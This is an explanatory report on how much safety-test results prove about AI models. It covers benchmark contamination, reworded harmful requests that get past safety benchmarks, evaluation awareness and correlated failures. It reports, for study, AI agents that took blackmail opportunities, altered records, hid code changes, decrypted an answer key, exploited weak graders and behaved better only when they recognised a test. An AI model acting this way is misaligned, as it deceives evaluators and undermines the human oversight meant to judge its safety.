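The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as those in GSM8k, so the researchers matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

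Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drops were consistent in several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Exposure to those problems therefore seems to explain some of the drop, but not all of it.

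These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they are a reason not to dismiss every score on a benchmark that models may have seen in training. Phi-2's score fell by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them. Mistral's smaller models also dropped, but its largest did not. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only one model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve the problems whether or not it has seen them.

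Training on close variants can have a larger effect. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The higher score reflected a real improvement at what Arena users ask for, but it was a poor guide to anything else.

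The leading coding benchmarks have had problems with both exposure and faulty items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on a test it had helped to create. The test has 500 tasks from open-source software, and automated checks decide whether the model's change to the code is correct. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as checks that require a function name not given in the instructions.

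About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter that the instructions didn't include, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. A model that passes an impossible task has probably seen the answer, so such tasks can be used to detect contamination.

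OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This proves the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that exposure added to any model's score.

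OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, and OpenAI did find tasks whose checks accept incomplete solutions.

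OpenAI uses results like these to help decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Leaked solutions raise the score and checks that reject correct answers lower it, but the two errors may not cancel out.

Agents with web access can also find answers while they take the test. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent must answer by searching the web. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the score of Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection system flagged 11 "unintended solutions" that the original system had missed. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model answered eight of the 11 correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

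A correction of a quarter of a percentage point hardly affects a comparison of search abilities, but it would be large for a claim about rare failures. Three undeserved passes in 1,266 is about 1 in 420, so a similar leak could hide every failure of a model that fails once in 1,000 items. The improved system may also have missed some cases, as the original did.

### Refusing the wordings in the test

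A developer can train a model to refuse each request in a public collection of harmful requests. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the underlying harm however someone asks for it. Only avoiding the harm supports a claim about real users, but either behavior could produce a high score on a test made of familiar wordings.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful tasks from AILuminate, the safety benchmark with the highest BenchRisk rating, and rewrote them in humanities styles without changing their aims. Across 31 leading models, the original requests got harmful answers 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones 55.75%. For users who write in these styles, the original score would understate the failure rate more than 14-fold.

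This doesn't prove that any developer trained on AILuminate. The models may have trained on other requests with similar wording, or unusual styles may make harm harder to recognise. *Intent Laundering* (2026) supports the first explanation. It found that public safety datasets repeatedly use the same conspicuous trigger words and contain many near-duplicates, so a model could score well by reacting to those words. Whatever the cause, a reviewer shouldn't apply the 3.84% to requests phrased differently.

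Guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach the main model, show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

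The headline gaps need careful reading because roughly 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the public set for that reason alone. The score of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught around a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, because it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

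Even that gap may not be due to contamination. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and some are hard to distinguish from legitimate business questions, so a guardrail might reasonably let them through. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of a change in style or difficulty. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts. But a guardrail that performs badly on old and new prompts alike also shows only a small drop, so accuracy on new prompts is a better basis for a safety claim.

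*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper drop for an existing attack detector that competes with the one it presents. The existing detector had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts published after the detector's release, its F1 score was 0, so it correctly flagged none of the attacks. Those prompts come from JailbreakBench, which Young counts among the public collections. A test item that is new to one model may have been in another's training data, so a report should state when the items became public and when the model's training ended.

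### Private, fresh and reworded tests

Developers can't train on test items that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such test sets under controlled access. These sets are expensive because someone has to write and check every item. GSM1k kept only 1,205 of the 2,108 problems written for it. The researchers discarded a third of the original problems because a second person got a different answer, and others for quality or to match the old test. OpenAI also points to GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, but calls the approach resource-intensive.

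Private items can still leak, because testers must send them to the developer's servers if the model runs there. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the items, but kept some unused problems in reserve. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers found the flawed coding tasks by reading them, which outsiders can't do with a private test.

Keeping a test private does not stop a developer from selecting the version that scores best. If a developer can submit twenty versions and see every score, the highest score will exceed that version's true rate, just as it would on a public test. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that leaderboards publish every score, with no option to withdraw one, and limit how many versions a company may test privately, for example to three at a time.

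Testers can also replace the questions regularly. Ulurmak and Kurban give the example of LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources. The new questions may differ in difficulty, so a lower score might only mean that they are harder. Without checks like those for GSM1k, it is hard to tell how much of a drop comes from contamination.

Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones, and it directly tests whether a refusal depends on particular phrases. But a reworded request may differ in meaning from the original, or be so vague that answering it is harmless. In mathematics, a program can produce endless new versions of a problem by changing the numbers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Once testers publish the reworded items, developers can train on them too.

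The remaining approach is to detect or prevent exposure to test material. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three filters for its training data. One removes documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another removes documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences also appear in a test (a token is a word or part of one). The last removes documents containing a canary string, a distinctive marker that test authors add so that developers can recognise and exclude their material.

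All three missed some questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, because the copies in the training data had different wording or formatting. In one answer, the last step of the model's faulty calculation was to add 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the original problem. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. A model that had also memorised a plausible solution would have been much harder to catch, so a search that finds no contamination doesn't prove there is none.

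A small private test, taken once and only by the final version, is probably better evidence for a safety claim than a large public one. Zero failures on 300 such items supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, at least for requests like those in the test. Even 5,000 public items without a failure may not support that bound if the model has trained on them.

### When training on a hazard reduces it

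Developers are supposed to fix the problems that tests reveal. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, it is sensible to train it on corrected examples, and its score should improve because it has become safer. Treating every such gain as cheating would discourage useful work. How much the gain should raise confidence in the chatbot's safety depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the training examples.

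Anthropic tried to stop models from misbehaving in fictional test scenarios, such as one that gives an agent an opportunity for blackmail, by training them on similar ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on automated audit measures that the training hadn't targeted. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it. After the training, a good score on the test would be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

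Training on broader material worked better. Anthropic used documents about the principles it wants its Claude models to follow and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. It reports that the improvement extended to situations unlike those in training. Such a gain is evidence of safety, even though the developer set out to improve the behaviour.

A benchmark score is evidence only about the situations tested. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, its researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding changes to code. This shows that the original scenario covered only some of the ways an agent can cause harm. It doesn't show that the improved training failed, because some of these agents may not have received it.

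Developers can measure how far a gain extends by holding back two sets of questions before training begins. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 10% of its answers, and its developer trains it on corrected answers about 40 common medicines. Its error rate is then 0% on the training questions, 1% on held-back questions about the same medicines, and 9% on held-back questions about other medicines. The perfect score on the training questions is no evidence of safety, but the fall from 10% to 1% is good evidence that the chatbot is safer for those 40 medicines. If users can ask about any medicine, the developer still has to address the 9% error rate on the others.

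## Models that recognise a test

A model can easily recognise a test it has never seen before if the test contains obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour.

Researchers measure test recognition in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse. They may ask a model to tell tests from real use, or check whether it writes, in its reasoning before an answer, that it is probably in a test. Recognition biases a score only if it changes the model's behaviour, so *A framework for eval awareness* treats recognition and behaviour as separate dimensions.

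Recognising a test can distort a model's capability scores as well as its safety scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted the answer key.

### How easily a model can tell

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read complete transcripts and classified each as real use or an evaluation. Automated monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitors also looked for "metagaming", a broader category of reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the task.

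| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Model states that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
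| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The detector did almost as well on two private OpenAI benchmarks, classifying 98.9% and 99.5% of the runs as tests. Keeping questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't make them look like ordinary use. Most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

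These detection rates probably overstate how often GPT-5.2 recognised a test while taking it. The detector read the whole transcript and had to say whether it was a test, whereas GPT-5.2 was working on a task and saw only what had happened so far. This may be why GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only 27% of the scheming runs.

The model may also have recognised some tests without writing that it had. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that anyone who monitors only a model's output will miss cases where the model recognises a test and acts on that without stating it. Most of the open-weight models in its survey almost never wrote that they were being tested, but this is weak evidence that they didn't recognise the tests.

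A fall in stated awareness is just as hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 model through its training. In a test that gives an agent a reason to falsify its logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between a late stage of training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about how it would be graded.

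### When a test makes a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations of agents than in production. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. The test tasks are long, and at some point the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. The researchers compared success rates in these tests with success rates in production on decisions that depend on a comparable distinction.

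The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. An experiment supports the view that such misunderstandings contributed to the gaps. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the correct objective and fell substantially when it was told an incorrect one.

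An agent cleaning up a company's files might find a notice saying that one folder needs a manager's approval. In ordinary work it would stop and ask, but in a test it may conclude that the evaluator wants to see whether it can finish the job without help, so it carries on. The evaluator would then record a violation that the agent wouldn't have committed at work. If the agent had instead guessed correctly that the test was about respecting restrictions, it might have been more careful than usual, and its score would have been too high.

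Other results suggest that a model's behaviour depends partly on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still conclude that it should follow dangerous instructions.

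But mentioning an evaluation can change the result. *WARP* tested browser agents on web content containing hidden instructions from an attacker. On one of four benchmarks, DoomArena, explicitly stating that this was an evaluation lowered the attackers' measured success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral statement of the same length didn't lower it. The purpose of such a test may be easier to guess than that of OpenAI's long agent tasks, which would explain why the results differ, but neither study establishes this.

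When agents misread a test, a fail loses more of its value as evidence than a pass does. Suppose 95% of safe agents pass a test and only 5% of unsafe agents do. A pass multiplies the odds that an agent is safe by 19, and a fail divides them by 19. Now suppose half of the agents that would have passed, safe and unsafe alike, misread the objective and fail. A pass still multiplies the odds by 19, because 47.5% of safe agents and 2.5% of unsafe ones now pass. But a fail divides them by only 1.9, because more than half of the safe agents now fail too.

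Hsu and Arnesen's finding is therefore a reason to investigate a poor score before concluding that an agent is dangerous. It doesn't justify adding a fixed number of points to every score, because the gap varies between models and a new model may guess the objective of the same test differently. Six models from one company are also too few to show that agents generally do worse in safety tests. Some of the gap may remain even when an agent understands the objective, if the test situations are harder than the real ones.

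### Test recognition in the newest Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company's internal investigations found the model more situationally aware than its recent predecessors, meaning that it was better at recognising circumstances such as being in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety.

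The model's system card, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, includes a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how strongly those states connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts reached the threshold for such a connection. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

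This measure is more relevant to a safety claim than a count of suspicious remarks, because it concerns the model's choices. But it doesn't show whether the model would have chosen better or worse in real use. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to adjust their confidence.

The audit would still provide some evidence if a reviewer threw out every affected transcript. With 2,000 transcripts and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 670. Without 43% of them, the bound is about 1 in 380. This assumes that the remaining transcripts cover equally dangerous situations and that the tools caught every case in which the model recognised the test. The first assumption is doubtful, since a dramatic scenario may be both more dangerous and easier to recognise as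 a test.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that a model can behave much better when it recognises a test. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

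This result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little, because the added line hints at what the benchmark measures. The result comes from a single task, which peralice chose because the line had seemed most revealing there in earlier work, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of such tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice looked beyond those tasks, including at a coding task that nobody had designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that holds up, users of the newer model may not see the threefold improvement measured on the benchmark.

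### What this does to the odds

How much a clean result is worth depends on how an unsafe model behaves when it recognises the test. Suppose such a model fails on a share u of requests in real use. In the test, it recognises a share r of the requests, and on a share h of those where it would otherwise have failed, it behaves well instead. Its failure rate in the test is then u(1 − rh). If a safe model fails at a rate s whether or not it recognises the test, a clean run of n requests multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

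((1 − s)/(1 − u(1 − rh)))ⁿ

The table uses 520 requests, an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 and a test that the model always recognises, so r is 1.

| Share of failures that recognition removes (h) | Factor if a safe model never fails | Factor if a safe model fails on 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 13.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 14 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 0.12 |

When a safe model also fails occasionally, a clean run can be evidence that the tested model is unsafe. Suppose a safe model fails on 1 request in 200, and an unsafe model would fail on 1 in 100 if it didn't recognise the test. If recognising the test prevents half of the unsafe model's failures, both models fail at the same rate and a clean run provides no evidence. If it prevents more than half, the unsafe model is more likely to produce a clean run, so a reviewer who knew this should become less confident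 that the model is safe after seeing one.

A larger test can make up for the evidence lost when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a safe model never fails and recognition removes 75% of an unsafe model's failures, passing a test with four times as many requests raises the odds that the model is safe by roughly the original factor. If recognition removes all of the unsafe model's failures, adding requests doesn't help.

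A test loses much less of its value as evidence if the model seldom recognises it. If the model recognised 5% of the requests as tests and behaved perfectly on those, the factor in the top row would fall only from 186 to about 143. OpenAI's detector took about 5% of simulated conversations for tests. The model's ability to notice a test may differ somewhat from the detector's, but this is still a strong argument for realistic tests.

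The formula treats each request separately, but a model might recognise a test as a whole and behave well throughout. Take the test that 95% of safe agents and 5% of unsafe ones pass. If recognition lets a share q of the unsafe agents that would have failed pass instead, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by

0.95/(0.05 + 0.95q)

The factor falls from 19 to 6.6 if q is 10%, 3.3 if q is 25% and 1.8 if q is 50%. As with test doubt, the factor has a ceiling that adding test items can't raise, and here it is 1/q.

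A fail is still strong evidence that an agent is unsafe. With q at 50%, unsafe agents fail 47.5% of the time and safe ones 5%, so a fail divides the odds that the agent is safe by 9.5.

### Measuring the share

To estimate h, testers need to run an unsafe model on the same tasks with and without recognition and compare how often it fails:

h = 1 − (failure rate with recognition)/(failure rate without recognition)

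The shortcut experiment, taken at face value, gives an h of about 79% (1 − 7/34) for Fable 5.2 and about 7% for Fable 5.1. The true share could be higher, because the models may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.

Adding a cue, as in that experiment, is the simplest method. Testers need a neutral cue for comparison, such as the one in *WARP*, because any extra sentence might change a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that testers should also vary the information the cue gives about the objective. Otherwise they may attribute the effect of a hint to the model's recognition of the test.

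Testers can also try to stop a model from recognising a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes deleting a model's reasoning about the test from its transcripts, after which covert misbehaviour increased. Testers can instead suppress the internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card in which Anthropic did this to one of its Claude models. Misbehaviour rose moderately, while most of the other signals and random changes to the model had much smaller effects. This makes it less likely that the intervention simply disrupted the model, and is good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

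These experiments use the developer's existing model, which may rarely misbehave in either condition. Positive controls would provide more failures to count, but they must be able to recognise tests and behave differently when they do.

Comparing test results with real use, as OpenAI has started to do regularly, can show whether a group of tests overstates or understates a model's success rate, provided the real situations are similar enough to the tests. This method doesn't require manipulating what the model recognises. However, it can't make this comparison for a harm that has never occurred in use.

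Even a direct experiment needs many runs when failures are rare. If testers ran 100 trials in each condition and saw 34 failures without recognition and 7 with it, the 95% interval for h would be roughly 56% to 90%. If the failure occurred only once in 1,000 runs without recognition, they would need about 34,000 runs in each condition to estimate h equally well.

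## Failures that occur together

Most sample-size calculations treat every item, image or component as an independent chance to fail. When failures tend to occur together, the same test results are weaker evidence of safety, and the harm can be much worse than the average failure rate suggests. For example, testers who run 100 tasks 340 times each get 34,000 results, but they learn a great deal about those tasks and little about any others.

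### Related items in a benchmark

Benchmark authors often write a modest number of templates and produce several versions of each. Kaur points out that a model tends to respond similarly to all versions of a template, so the number of items overstates how much a tester learns. For example, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests might contain ten versions of each of 52 templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine refusals are weaker evidence than refusals of nine unrelated requests.

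The loss depends on the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two items in the same group. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and let v be the variance of a single outcome. In a group of m items, each item contributes v to the variance of the group's total, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρv. Then

variance of a group's total = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

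For independent items the variance would be mv, so grouping multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the groups are independent of one another, grouping does the same to the variance of the overall failure rate. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of independent items, which means that

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 items count as about 274 independent items. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they count as about 153. If the correlation is 1, each group of ten counts as one item, and the whole benchmark counts as 52.

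By the same formula, writing ten more versions of each of the 52 templates would raise the effective sample size from 274 to 359, while writing 52 new templates with ten versions each would raise it to 547.

Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate when testers use it to weigh a clean result. A better method, the beta-binomial model, gives each group its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, a clean run of 520 items is 6.2 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 200 as it is if the rate is 1 in 100. The factor would be 13.7 if the items were independent, and 4.0 if the tester replaced 520 with 274. Compared with treating the items as independent, the beta-binomial model raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to 0.82%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every outcome is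 the same. They have to estimate it from a model that fails some of the requests, or assume a cautiously high value.

What a tester counts as one item also matters. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. The card reports that on four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

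A claim about the answers users receive depends on the share of answers that are harmful, while a claim about someone who tries the same request five times depends on the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer. The testers could not have treated the 1,640 answers as independent, because some prompts are clearly much riskier than others. The model went wrong in about half of its answers to one flagged prompt. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.5, the 1,640 answers would count as about 547 independent ones. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the nine reported how strongly the results depended on one another.

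### Misses that last

The traffic cone detector that Herd and Heinemann examined missed 106 of 2,440 cones, or 4.3%. Suppose a car is in danger if it misses the same cone in ten frames in a row. The probability of this depends on whether misses in successive frames are independent, which can't be determined from the miss rate. If they are independent, the probability is 0.043 to the tenth power, or about 2 in 100 trillion. If whatever causes a miss in the first frame, such as an object hiding the cone, is still there in the next nine, the probability is about 4 in 100, the same as for a single miss.

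Most real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that a miss in one frame continues into the next. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.043 × c⁹:

| Chance that a miss continues | Average length of a run of misses | Probability of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (independent frames) | about 1 frame | 1 in 42 trillion |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 12,000 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1 in 170 |
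| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 59 |
| 100% | unlimited | 1 in 23 |

Whether the car can brake in time depends on how long it goes without detecting a particular object. Suppose a car travels at 30 km/h, needs 22 metres to stop and could first detect an obstacle at 40 metres. It can travel 18 metres before it must brake, which takes about 2.2 seconds, or some 21 frames at ten frames a second. Scattered misses during the approach would hardly matter, but missing the first 22 frames in a row would make a collision unavoidable. A safety claim about braking must therefore be based on the share of approaches in which the detector finds the object too late, which can't be calculated from the overall miss rate.

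To measure persistence, testers need continuous recordings rather than separate photographs, with each object labelled as the same one from frame to frame. They could then calculate how often a miss continues into the next frame, but it is safer to count the approaches that contain a dangerously long run of misses. An average value of c can hide a few unusual objects that the detector never finds.

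The sample size is then the number of approaches. By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a dangerous run support a rate below 1 in 100, whether each recording has 50 frames or 500. The approaches also need to cover different objects, places and weather, because 300 drives past one cone would mostly repeat the same test.

Monitoring after release has the same problem. Herd and Heinemann treat successive groups of frames as independent in their ten-frame updates, and leave the correlation between groups to future work. The detector in their simulated drive probably missed several cones because other cones blocked its view, and such an obstruction can easily last more than a second. A long view of one clearly visible cone would likewise count as many separate successes, so the calculated uncertainty shrinks too quickly.

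### Why separate components fail on the same inputs

Developers often add a second component to catch the failures of the first. Suppose a chat service has two filters, built by separate teams, and each misses 1% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, only 1 harmful request in 10,000 gets past both filters.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this multiplication is usually wrong even if the teams never communicate. They imagine picking programs at random from all those that developers might write for a task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for an input chosen at random, the probability that both fail is the average of θ². A variance equals the average of the squares minus the square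 of the average, which gives

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second term is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 2% of harmful requests are in an unusual style, each filter independently has a 50% chance of missing such a request, and neither misses any others. Each filter still misses 1% of harmful requests overall. But the probability that both miss a request is 0.02 × 0.5², or 1 in 200, which is fifty times as high as multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest. If the first filter misses a request, it must be in the unusual style, so the second has a 50% chance of missing it too.

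A similar problem arises when several programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee consider hypothetical programs that each fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be wrong on fewer than one in a billion inputs. When inputs vary in difficulty as much as they assume, it takes 17 programs to achieve that rate. And on an input that most programs get wrong, adding more programs makes a wrong majority even more likely.

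The result changes if the two teams work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each development method to have its own difficulties, θA and θB. The probability that both programs fail is then

(average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second filter catches every request in the first unusual style but misses half the requests in a different one, which also makes up 2% of the total. Each filter still misses 1% of requests, but they never miss the same one. Different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Negative covariance seems unlikely in practice, according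 to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case.

This is a good reason to pair a camera with radar, which doesn't need light, rather than with a second camera. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that even then, redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power.

### An experiment with people, repeated with AI

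Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million cases and checked the answers against a program they had strong reason to trust.

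Six of the versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. On two cases, eight versions failed together.

All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified in a first analysis appeared in programs by students from both universities. Several programmers, for instance, forgot one possible arrangement when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They also cautioned that the programs were short and that the result might not hold for other tasks.

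Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents, using 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failure in a million cases | 6 | 27 |
| Cases in which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
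| Expected number if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

Programs often failed on the same cases even when they were written by different companies' agents or in different programming languages. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

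Redundancy still improved reliability on average. In the 1986 experiment, according to the review *Modelling software design diversity*, the average group of three voting programs was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. For the AI-written programs, voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that was responsible for 56% of all the failures, while the other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each.

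The launch program is only one task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs' failures had been independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

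A developer can't take two components that each fail once in 1,000 uses and claim that both fail together once in a million, unless there is good reason to think their failures are independent. Otherwise, the developer has to test the components together and count their joint failures. Supporting a joint failure rate of at most one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million tests without a joint failure. For life-critical systems, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates these systems need.

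### Graders with the same blind spots

Testers now often use one language model to grade another. Suppose a model answers a question about how to make a dangerous chemical because it fails to link the old trade name in the question to that chemical. A grader built on the same model will probably miss the link too and mark the answer as harmless.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

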